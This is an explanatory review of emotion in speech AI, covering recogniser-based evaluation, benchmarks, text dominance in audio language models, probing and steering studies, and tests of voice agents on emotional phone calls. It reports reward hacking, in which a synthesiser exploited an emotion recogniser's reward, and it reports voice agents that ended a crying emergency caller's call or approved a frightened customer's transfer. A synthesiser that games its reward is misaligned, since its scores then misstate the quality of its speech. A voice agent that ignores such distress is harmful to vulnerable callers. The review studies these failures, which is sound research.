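Many developers use emotion recognisers to check synthetic speech, because human listeners are slow and expensive. *LUCY* (2025) used Emotion2vec to label the emotion in a conversational model's spoken replies in a 1,500-item test. Emotion2vec has no category for sounding sorry, so the test counted "other" answers as "sorry", even though a strange noise could also have been labelled "other".

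Ge and colleagues compared how often people heard a clear emotion in speech from several synthesisers with how often Emotion2vec gave the intended label. They found no strong positive relationship, so a developer who chose a voice by its Emotion2vec score could reject the one people find most expressive. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) describes a safer procedure, in which both human listeners and a recogniser check the synthetic clips.

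The risk is greater when developers use the recogniser's score as a reward during training. In a method called DiffRO, the recogniser works directly on the synthesiser's tokens. If *θ* stands for the synthesiser's adjustable settings, *τ* for the tokens it produces and *R* for the reward, training follows

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial \theta}$$

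The first term gives the changes to the tokens that would raise the recogniser's score, and the second connects those changes to the synthesiser's settings. This makes training efficient, but it also means the synthesiser learns efficiently to exploit the recogniser's mistakes. If a mouth click raises the score for anger, the synthesiser will learn to produce more mouth clicks.

Wang, Gao and colleagues observed roughly this. Their synthesiser learned to add unnatural clicks and harsh consonants, which earned high rewards but made the speech sound worse, a problem known as reward hacking. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each version of the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

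| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| With training on emotional clips | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| With rewards from an ordinary recogniser | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| With rewards from a more robust recogniser | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Rewards from the ordinary recogniser appeared to improve emotion but reduce naturalness, although the 95% intervals overlap with those for training on emotional clips alone. A developer who looked only at the recogniser's scores would have missed the apparent drop in naturalness.

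Wang, Gao and colleagues made the recogniser harder to fool in three ways. First, they softened the labels so that it wouldn't learn to give one emotion a probability of 100%. With five emotions, a clip labelled "angry" counted as 92% angry and 2% each of the others. Second, they mixed short pieces of different clips and weighted the labels by each piece's length and energy. Third, they trained the recogniser to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its internal values. Accuracy on other datasets also improved, from 64% to 82% on one Mandarin collection and from 66% to 68% on IEMOCAP.

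Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *HPRO*, attribute reward hacking partly to tokens that carry words and emotion together, so a change that strengthens the emotion can damage the words. A single score for a whole sentence also gives little guidance about which part to change. They separated the information about words from the information about style, and rewarded the synthesiser for short slices of sound and single words as well as whole sentences. The share of wrong words fell from 5.5% for CosyVoice 2 to 4.0%, and the average emotion rating from 18 listeners rose from 3.53 to 3.65.

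In Nie and colleagues' results, listeners gave IndexTTS 2 the highest emotion rating of the five systems, 3.69, but its automatic score for emotional similarity to the target speech was the lowest. The researchers suggest that it produces intense but stereotyped emotions. If so, the listeners and the software may both have been right, because the listeners judged whether the emotion suited the words, while the software measured how closely it matched a particular recording. The researchers' own system had the highest automatic score, but that score is designed in the same way as the rewards used to train the system.

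A developer can still use a recogniser to find obvious failures, but should first check that it agrees with human listeners on speech from the synthesiser being tested. If the developer then uses the recogniser as a reward in training, they should repeat the check afterwards, since training may have changed the speech in ways the first check didn't cover.

### Real World VoiceEQ

Most studies measure either speaking or listening. Real World VoiceEQ, which the company Hume AI released in July 2026, measures both. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* concludes that voice models are now "better at speaking than actually listening".

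To test speaking in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 31 configurations of text-to-speech systems without knowing which system they were hearing. The tests of expressiveness covered requested emotions, sarcasm, hidden meanings and changes of emotion mid-sentence. Gemini 3.1 Flash came first with 3.64 out of 5, and also led on acting with 3.97.

In a listening test, audio language models had to choose the main emotion in each of 150 clips from a list of 48 emotions. The best system got 22.7% right. In another test, the models were given two clips and had to pick the one that expressed a given emotion more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right for 88.5% of the 200 pairs.

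Ayllon and colleagues conclude that models are much better at comparing emotions than at naming them. The number of options explains at least part of the difference, as they partly acknowledge. Guessing would score about 2% on the naming test, which has 48 options, and 50% on the comparison test, so the 22.7% score on naming is much better than it looks. On the pi index, which adjusts for the number of options, naming scores slightly higher than comparing, at 0.93 against 0.89. The index isn't conclusive, though, because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen, and many of the 48 emotions are close in meaning.

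The benchmark also tested 15 systems that hold spoken conversations. For a measure called emotion understanding, people judged whether the systems responded appropriately to emotionally ambiguous speech. A cascade built on GPT-4o scored highest, at 3.36, just ahead of GPT-Realtime-2, a realtime voice system, at 3.34. A system can therefore do well on this measure by responding sensibly to the words, even with little or no access to the tone.

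A more direct test compared each system's responses to audio with its responses to a transcript of the same words. On nine natural scenarios, audio raised the scores of four systems and lowered those of ten. On ten scripted scenarios, it raised the scores of ten and lowered those of five. For nine systems, audio helped on one set and hurt on the other. GPT-Realtime-2 was more consistent, gaining 0.17 points from audio on both. With so few scenarios, the figures for any one system are uncertain, but the results show that a model can receive a voice without benefiting much from it.

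Ayllon and colleagues also tested whether audio language models could replace human raters for synthetic speech. The models' ratings of expressiveness had an average correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings. The average fell to 0.25 when it excluded tests in which the text or an instruction made the intended emotion clear. Audio language models may therefore be poor at rating expressiveness for much the same reason that they are poor at recognising emotion in speech.

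Hume has a commercial interest in these results because it sells voice models, including TADA, one of the text-to-speech systems it tested. Hume AI's *Real World VoiceEQ Bench* page also invites companies to have Hume evaluate their models for failures that ordinary tests miss. In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several engineers as part of a licensing deal, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Google's Gemini models lead many of the benchmark's categories. None of this shows that the results are biased, and blind ratings offer some protection, but outside researchers should repeat the tests.

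### Comparing speaking with listening

A rating of 3.64 out of 5 and an accuracy of 22.7% are on different scales, so they can't show that AI is better at producing emotional speech than recognising it. The rating would probably change if the listeners were professional actors, and the accuracy would change with a shorter list of emotions. Hume AI itself has argued that the industry can build systems that speak well before it can measure whether they listen well. Part of the apparent gap could come from having better tests for speaking than for listening.

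A fairer test would use people and machines as both speakers and listeners. Human actors and a synthesiser would express the same emotions in the same sentences, and people and a recogniser would choose from the same list of emotions. Researchers would judge the synthesiser by comparing how often people correctly identify the emotion in its speech and in the actors' speech. They would judge the recogniser by comparing how often it and the people correctly identify the emotion in the actors' speech.

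Existing studies cover parts of this design. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with AI-converted voices, the machine did somewhat worse than humans as a speaker. Ge and colleagues tested a machine listener on human and synthetic voices, but their human annotators knew the intended emotion and heard only the synthetic clips. None of these studies tested all four combinations of human and machine speakers and listeners, so the size of the gap between speaking and listening is unknown.

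### The case that synthesis is harder

Some researchers think emotion is harder to produce in speech than to recognise. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a model that uses a speaker's face and voice to recognise emotion and generate speech. Its developers found generation "more challenging" because the spoken replies sometimes failed to convey the intended emotion. When they changed the emotion label in the prompt, for example from angry to happy, the new speech still mostly followed the original speaker's emotion. But they used Qwen2-Audio to measure the emotion of the generated speech, so some of the apparent failures may have been measurement errors.

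Stronger evidence comes from human listeners, who heard no distinct emotion in speech from most of the synthesisers that Ge and colleagues tried. In Hume's tests, some systems that kept a consistent voice produced only weak laughs, screams and gasps when asked for them. The best system scored 3.64 for expressiveness, which still left plenty of room for improvement.

Plentiful training data doesn't automatically solve this. Nie and colleagues argue that standard training pulls a synthesiser towards average prosody. If half the recordings of a line are furious and half are coldly angry, the average may sound only mildly annoyed. A recogniser can label both versions "angry", but a synthesiser has to choose one and produce it convincingly throughout.

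Recognition can also look easy when a model's training data matches the test. Under those conditions, Emotion2vec scored 99.64% on human TESS clips and 91.84% on synthetic ones. So the claim that producing emotion is easier holds best when a developer chooses the emotion, needs only one good clip and can discard the failures, roughly as an audiobook producer does.

A phone service has to get the delivery right on the first try in every reply. If the voice sounds right in 80% of replies and the errors are independent, a call with ten replies has about an 11% chance of having no mistakes. A longer call can help a recogniser, however, because each turn adds evidence about how the caller sounds.

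## Why audio language models follow the words over the tone

An audio language model can receive a recording of someone sobbing "everything is fine" and answer that the speaker is calm. Researchers call this text dominance, the tendency to follow the words when the voice conveys something different. Unlike the language model in a cascade, an audio language model receives the sound of the sobbing, so the cause must lie in how it processes that sound.

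### From sound to answer

The audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers. Many models use an encoder from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. A projector, usually a much smaller network, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for text. The language model then passes them and the written question through a stack of layers, often about 30. At each layer, every piece of the input has a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model chooses the first word of its answer from the last layer's hidden state for the last piece of the input.

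*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the encoder or projector discards the sobbing, so the language model receives little more than the words. In an interpretation failure, the sobbing reaches the language model, but the hidden states represent it as something else, such as laughter. In an underuse failure, the hidden states represent distress correctly, but the model still answers "calm".

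Each failure produces the same answer, so a test that scores only answers can't distinguish between them. Developers need to know which failure they have, because a better encoder could preserve the sobbing but wouldn't make the language model use it.

### Tests that separate words from tone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN from existing collections of emotional speech. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions cover four situations: actors saying neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions, speakers using words that match their tone, television characters saying sarcastic lines whose words conflict with their tone, and people making wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs.

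The table shows the accuracy of the five audio models. In the column marked "with transcript", the models received the words in writing as well as the recording.

| Model | Neutral words | Neutral words, with transcript | Matching words | Conflicting words | Wordless sounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
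| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Always choosing the most common emotion | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% on the neutral sentences, so most of the models got some information from the tone. But Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy dropped from 34.0% to 19.8% when it also received the transcript. Everything in the transcript was already in the recording, so the drop is good evidence of text dominance. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so the effect isn't universal.

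The scores for conflicting words look respectable until one compares them with the last row. From the recording alone, no model did as well as a program that always chose the most common emotion. Chen and colleagues also calculated what each model would score if its answers were shuffled among the clips. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of clips with that emotion, the expected score is

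$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

For Baichuan-Omni-1.5 this is 31.0%, not far below its real score of 36.0%. The models labelled many of the sarcastic lines "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the actual emotion was. They seem to have detected the sarcasm but not the emotion the speaker was expressing.

Text dominance can't explain the poor results on laughs and sighs, because those clips contain no words. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled most of them "neutral". The models also had trouble recognising vocal emotion itself.

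Corrêa and colleagues created sharper conflicts between words and tone in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. They used GPT-4.5 to write 104 sentences that named an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), implied one or were neutral. Three synthesisers spoke every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, producing 1,248 clips. The researchers then told four audio language models to ignore the words and name the emotion in the voice.

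When a sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the voice in 25% to 29% of clips and the words in 80% to 100%. Each sentence had four versions, and the voice matched the words in one of them, so a model that always followed the words would score 25% on the voice, the same as if it guessed among the four options. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, always followed the words on one synthesiser's clips, scoring 100% for the words and 25% for the voice.

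Corrêa and colleagues summarised the results with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.08 between the models' answers and the voice, and 0.65 between their answers and the words.

Some of the clips were unconvincing. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 62% of the best synthesiser's clips, 39% of the worst one's and 71% of human recordings. But when the sentence named an emotion, the models followed the voice no more often on the best synthesiser's clips than on the others. An ordinary emotion recogniser identified the voice's emotion in about half of all clips, so the sound contained usable cues.

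These models also overlook properties of a voice other than emotion. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) tested 12 models on ten properties, including age, gender, emotion, pitch and speed. Their benchmark, VoxParadox, has 200 synthetic clips for each property, in which the words contradict the voice. For example, an elderly speaker might claim to be a child, or a sad one might claim to be happy. On average, the models chose the answer that matched the voice 15% of the time and the answer that matched the words 64% of the time.

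On the emotion questions, GPT-4o Audio got none of the 200 clips right, Qwen3-Omni got one and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12. Kimi-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got 79% right, so text dominance isn't inevitable. But it scored only 7.5% on pitch, which suggests that it hadn't learned to rely on the voice in general.

Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves much of the sound of the voice. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy across the ten properties rose from 17.4% to 38.8%, and the share of its answers that matched the words fell from 68.5% to 28.9%. This means the model could make some use of the voice when there were no intelligible words to mislead it.

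### Newer models

Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni are old by the standards of late 2026. In a more recent study, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on 92 tasks from six existing benchmarks. They calculated how much each recording contributed beyond its words in two ways:

$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{recording}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{synthetic reading}}$$

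$$H = \text{accuracy}_{\text{recording and transcript}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{transcript}}$$

For *S*, text-to-speech software read the transcript aloud, so the model received the same words in a different voice. A model that used only the words would score about zero on both measures. The table gives the results for 30 tasks about the recording as a whole, such as identifying the speaker's emotion, accent or gender.

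| Model | Accuracy with the recording | *S* (points) | *H* (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gets much more from the voice than the open models do. However, the tasks also include detecting background noise and counting speakers, so the scores don't measure emotion recognition alone. In most of the tasks, the words didn't conflict with the voice, so Gemini 3.1 Pro might still follow the words when they do.

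Other tests from autumn 2026 found that the problem persists. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave models a recording and written text that contradicted it, such as a transcript that described a female speaker as male. The models followed the text 78% of the time on average.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's gpt-realtime family on recordings of people in pain. The models were nearly perfect at detecting pain when the speakers put it into words, but no better than chance when the speakers read neutral sentences. Most of the models almost always answered "no pain". The model gpt-realtime made the opposite mistake. Its answers depended on the sound, but not in a useful way, and it answered "pain" for 85% of the clips from people who weren't in pain.

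Models from the same company can differ greatly in how much their answers change with tone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on sentences spoken in seven styles. For 31% of the sentences, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio gave all seven versions the same tone label, while its successor Qwen2.5-Omni did so for only 0.6%. But an answer can change with the tone and still be wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni got only 3% of the emotion questions in VoxParadox right.

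The newest realtime voice systems may do better. Peng, Nuchged and Yao didn't test GPT‑Live, and Google released Gemini 4 Live after their paper appeared.

### Looking for the emotion inside the model

To find out where the tone is lost, Peng and Nuchged examined the internal values of four open models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. They used three sets of recordings in which the same speakers said the same or nearly the same words in different ways. In IViE, 72 people read three sentences as questions and as statements. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors say neutrally worded sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on CREMA-D, so the researchers excluded that pair and tested the other 11 pairs of model and task.

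They used linear probes to check whether the tone reached the language model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values without changing the network. If *h* is the list of values for a clip, averaged over time, the probe's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The researchers train the weights *W* and *b* on labelled clips, then test the probe on new speakers. High accuracy means that the emotion is easy to extract from the values.

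From the values that the projector passed to the language model, the probes identified the emotion in about 70% of VESUS clips for three of the models. For two of these, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, they identified it in 88% and 92% of CREMA-D clips. Guessing would score 25%. For Phi-4 the figures were only 42% and 54%, no better than for a copy of its encoder with random weights. Phi-4's errors on emotion therefore look like failures to perceive it.

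Next, they used the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its final hidden state into scores for possible words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model is forming. Unlike a probe, it needs no training on labelled clips.

The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well these scores separated the emotions. For anger, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen angry clip has a higher "angry" score than a randomly chosen clip of another emotion, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted an emotion as clearly represented if its AUC was at least 0.75, and 8 of the 11 pairs met this threshold.

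Finally, they measured how much of this information affected the answers. The model answered the same question from the recording, from the transcript alone, and from a transcript with the emotion stated, such as "The speaker says (with anger)" followed by the words. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{text baseline}}{\text{text with stated cue} - \text{text baseline}}$$

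Each term is the model's recall. A recovery of 0% means the recording helped no more than the transcript did, and 100% means it helped as much as being told the emotion.

For example, on an additional emotional dataset called ESD, Audio Flamingo 3's average recall was 0.207 from the transcript, 0.680 from the recording and 0.991 with the emotion stated:

$$\frac{0.680 - 0.207}{0.991 - 0.207} = \frac{0.473}{0.784} \approx 60\%$$

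The next table gives the recovery for each of the 11 main pairs and the researchers' diagnosis.

| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underused | 92%, used | 43%, underused |
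| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | left out | 59%, underused |

In seven of the 11 pairs, the hidden states represented the cue but the model underused it in its answers. In the most striking case, DeSTA2.5 answered "statement" for every clip, even though a linear classifier could perfectly separate questions from statements using the model's hidden states. This can happen if the score for "question" rises when the speaker asks a question but stays below the score for "statement".

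Peng and Nuchged conclude that when audio language models fail on prosody, they have usually perceived it but not used it. Their evidence on emotion is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Four of the seven cases of underuse concern questions and statements. Of the seven pairs that test emotion, three show underuse, two show a perception failure, one shows a partial misreading and one shows almost no failure.

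The recovery formula also sets a demanding standard. An actor's anger can be ambiguous in a way that a written note that someone spoke "with anger" is not. Listeners missed the intended emotion in most CREMA-D clips when they had only the voice, so a model could use everything an ordinary listener notices and still score well below 100%. The linear probes did better than those listeners partly because they had trained on thousands of labelled clips.

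Still, other researchers have found the same gap. Pang and colleagues found that linear probes on Audio Flamingo 3 were far more accurate than the model's own answers. Peng and colleagues found that a probe on the fourth layer of Google's Gemma-4 12B identified the higher-pitched of two passages 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers gave it the start and end of each passage.

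### Changing the hidden states

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test whether these hidden states affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged changed them and observed what happened. They averaged the hidden states for angry clips and for neutral clips, took the difference *d* between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state of each new clip:

$$d = \mu_{\text{angry}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

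The change affected one layer, at the position just before the model's answer. Qwen2.5-Omni had to classify CREMA-D speakers as sounding angry or neutral. Its recall for anger was 0.366 without the change (*α* = 0), 0.759 with *α* = 1, and 1.000 with *α* = 2.

This doesn't repair the model, because the researchers added the same direction to every clip, and the model then labelled some neutral clips "angry" as well. A program that always answered "angry" would also have a recall of 1.000. The experiment does show that this part of the hidden state influences the answer. When the researchers repeated it with other models and contrasts, the answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 cases.

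They also swapped hidden states between real recordings. When they replaced Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden state for a neutral CREMA-D clip with the one from a matching angry clip, the log-odds of "angry" rose by 3.37 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 29. The reverse swap lowered the odds by about the same factor, while a swap at the first layer had almost no effect.

Further analysis broke the hidden states down into tens of thousands of simpler features. In most cases, changing between 33 and 102 of these features was enough to produce similar shifts. On CREMA-D, the most influential features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 tended to follow loudness. Because loudness is mainly a cue to arousal, these features may not be enough to distinguish anger from excitement.

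Banerjee and colleagues instead tried to weaken the text's influence on Qwen2-Audio, using a technique that stops one part of the input from drawing on another. In multiple-choice questions, stopping the answer from drawing directly on the misleading text made no difference, and the model still followed the text 98% of the time. When the model wrote its answers freely, stopping every new word from drawing on the misleading text in its middle layers cut the share of answers that followed the text from 100% to 38%.

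The misleading text seems to influence the answer indirectly, through other parts of the input. A phone service couldn't easily use this method, because it would have to know in advance which of the caller's words were misleading.

### Where the preference comes from

Developers usually build an audio language model by teaching a text-trained language model to process sound. Chen and colleagues suggest that the resulting model may rely more on words because of this origin. This is plausible, and Banerjee and colleagues estimated that text had about 18 times as much influence as audio on Qwen2-Audio's answers. But Qwen2.5-Omni was also built from a text model, and its answers vary much more with tone than Qwen2-Audio's do. Starting with a text model therefore doesn't determine how much the finished system uses the voice.

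Words can also cause errors in software that has no text model. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that Emotion2vec and general speech networks such as WavLM lose accuracy when words and tone conflict. One of its examples is a soldier recording a loving message to his parents in a voice that trembles with terror.

Another explanation is that the encoder may lose information about tone. An encoder trained for transcription should represent "fine" the same way whether the speaker is sobbing or laughing, because the transcript is the same. Pang and colleagues found that cues such as pitch and loudness were clearer in the middle layers of Audio Flamingo 3's encoder than in its last layer, whose output passes through a projector to the language model. Some cues became even weaker at the projector.

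CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, kept more of this detail in its later layers. But lost detail can't be the whole explanation, because information about emotion survived the encoder and projector in three of the four models that Peng and Nuchged examined. Gemma-4 12B has no separate encoder, and it still failed to use cues that probes could find.

The third explanation is that training seldom rewards a model for using the tone. In most recordings, the words are enough to answer the question or they match the tone, so a model can get nearly all its training examples right by following the words.

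*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) supports this with an experiment on an audio embedding model, which turns clips into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Adding recordings of spoken words to the training data raised the model's accuracy at spotting keywords by 76 percentage points but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion by 14 points, to 21%. Brief training on CREMA-D's repeated sentences then raised emotion accuracy to 54% and lowered keyword accuracy by only six points, so the model could learn both tasks.

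This explanation has the best support, and it partly accounts for the other two. An encoder discards tone because transcription doesn't require it, and a text model's preference for words persists if later training doesn't correct it. If this explanation is right, suitable training should help.

### Training models to use the tone

Adding some emotional speech to the training data isn't enough to make a model use tone reliably. Audio Flamingo 3, released in 2025, was trained on acted emotional recordings. It made good use of the tone in CREMA-D, but it recovered only 43% on VESUS. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, it nearly always followed the words when they named an emotion.

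Pang and colleagues changed both the model's input and its training. Instead of using only the encoder's last layer, they combined it with four earlier ones:

$$\tilde{Z} = \sum_l \alpha_l\,P_l(H_l)$$

*H*ₗ is the output of encoder layer *l*, *P*ₗ is a projector for that layer and *α*ₗ is its weight. A small network reads the question and sets the weights, so it can favour the layers where pitch is clearest when the question is about pitch. The language model was then fine-tuned, and finally trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to prefer the right ones. None of the training used VoxParadox.

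| Model and training | All ten properties | Emotion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 17.4% | 24.5% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| With layer mixing and fine-tuning | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| With the preference step added | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| With layer mixing and fine-tuning | 68.7% | 78.5% |
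| With the preference step added | 72.3% | 77.5% |

For Qwen2-Audio, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in emotion recognition, which fits the view that the original training caused the problem. Audio Flamingo 3 gained more from mixing layers.

A model could improve on VoxParadox by learning to reject the answer stated in the words. Gender questions have two options, so this would give a perfect score, and both models did reach 100% on them. Emotion questions have four options, so a model would still have to guess among three and would score about 33%. Both models did far better than that on emotion, so they must have been using the voice. Audio Flamingo 3 also improved from 37.7% to 54.8% on the parts of another benchmark that deal with vocal delivery.

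Peng and colleagues left the structure of the model alone. They added a small set of trainable weights to the layers of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni where vocal cues were fading, and trained these on 219 hours of audio. To stop the models from becoming worse at understanding words, they used the training objective

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \parallel p_{\text{new}})$$

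The first term penalises wrong answers about the voice. The second penalises differences between the new model's answers and the original model's on a separate set of questions, mostly about content. Gemma's accuracy on tasks that depend on words fell by 10.5 points without the second term and rose by 0.8 points with it.

Gemma's accuracy at naming emotions in IEMOCAP rose from 11.8% to 38.9%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 47.8% to 57.0%. On seven tasks about emotion or sarcasm in conversation, whose question formats hadn't appeared in the training, average accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni but fell by 4.1 for Gemma. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on using question formats similar to those in the training.

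It is less clear whether such gains hold when the words give no help. In Peng, Nuchged and Yao's study, the advantage of the original recording over a synthetic reading of the same words (*S*) grew from 18.3 to 30.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and from −0.4 to 12.6 for Gemma, so both models had learned to use more of the sound. But these figures cover all 30 tasks about the recording as a whole, and emotion is only part of what those tasks test.

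*SpeechSense* (2026) tests this more directly, using speech whose words are neutral. Fine-tuning on this material raised the accuracy of audio language models by up to 50 points. The best reached 57%, compared with 27% for the best model given only the text, so most of the gain must have come from the voice. Speech encoders with no language model also improved, from near chance to a macro-F1 of 42–45%.

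However, the training and test clips came from the same collection. The embedding model in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* passed a harder test, because it was trained on CREMA-D and improved on RAVDESS. But it isn't a language model, and both collections consist of actors repeating fixed sentences. The gains hold on matched-content tests that resemble the training material, but there is much less evidence that they hold for spontaneous speech from unfamiliar speakers.

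Most of this training also teaches models to answer questions about a voice, but callers don't ask a phone service how they sound. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) describes a test that is closer to conversation. It presents the same neutrally worded sentence spoken in two contrasting emotions, with two possible replies, and the model has to choose the reply that suits the speaker's tone. A model trained to label sadness correctly could still choose the cheerful reply when the speaker sounds sad.

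## When a voice agent hears an emotion but does not act on it

A model can use the tone it hears to choose a suitable reply. Voice agents have to do more, because they also take actions such as approving a payment or ending an emergency call. They do this through tool calls, short structured commands that other software carries out. An agent can detect fear in a caller's voice and still choose a command based only on the caller's words.

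### Three phone calls

Bartelds and colleagues tested four realtime voice systems on calls in which the caller's words pointed to one action and the voice to another. The systems were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.

As an emergency dispatcher, the system called back a number that had just disconnected. The caller was crying but said everything was fine, and the dispatcher should have arranged for someone to check on them. As a bank's fraud agent, it asked a customer to confirm an $8,400 transfer. The customer agreed in a frightened voice, which can mean someone is forcing them, so the agent should have referred the transfer to staff. As a recruiter for a food drive, it should not have enrolled someone who said "Sign me up" in a mocking voice.

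Each call also had a calm or sincere version with the same opening words. After the opening, GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's lines without naming the emotion, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in the same tone as the opening. Each system handled each version of every call five times.

The systems followed the caller's words in 59 of the 60 calls with a crying, frightened or sarcastic caller. In the other call, GPT-Realtime-2 didn't approve a frightened caller's transfer. None of the systems commented on the sarcasm, although the recruiter's instructions already told it to listen for whether the caller's agreement matched their actual willingness.

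Yet three of the four systems could usually recognise the emotion. When Bartelds and colleagues played the opening clips and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the speaker sounded frightened, these three answered yes far more often for the emotional clip than for its calm or sincere version. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right every time. A text model that read only the words never answered "frightened" and answered "sarcastic" in only five of 20 attempts, so the three systems must have relied largely on the voice. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, couldn't reliably tell the clips apart, but it made the same decisions as the others.

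The yes-or-no test was separate from the calls, so it doesn't show that a system had registered the crying when it hung up. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, interprets the result more cautiously, suggesting that the systems don't recognise the emotion unless someone asks. If so, the dispatcher never judged the caller to be distressed. The caller is equally badly served either way, but the remedy could differ. An agent that doesn't recognise distress needs a prompt to check for it, whereas one that recognises it and carries on needs instructions on how to respond.

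### Telling the agent to listen

Bartelds and colleagues tried both remedies. In the "attend" instruction, they told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. In the "override" instruction, they also told it not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each system acted on the voice.

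| System | Crying caller, attend | Crying caller, override | Frightened transfer, attend | Frightened transfer, override | Sarcastic volunteer, attend | Sarcastic volunteer, override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

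Even with the instructions, the AI dispatchers almost never kept the crying caller on the line. The instructions led them to mention the caller's distress more often, especially under the override instruction, but they then ended the call anyway. Failing to notice the distress can't explain why they ended those calls.

The override instruction worked much better at the bank. The systems escalated 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and still approved 16 of the 20 requested in a calm voice. The attend instruction did little. GPT-Realtime-2 escalated three frightened-voice requests under it, but also three calm-voice ones, so it had probably become more likely to escalate any transfer.

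The setting may explain why the bank and dispatcher results differed. A fraud agent has reason to be suspicious and an obvious alternative to approving the transfer. The dispatcher's instructions described the call as a short, routine callback, which may have encouraged the systems to finish it. Nobody has tested this by rewriting the prompt.

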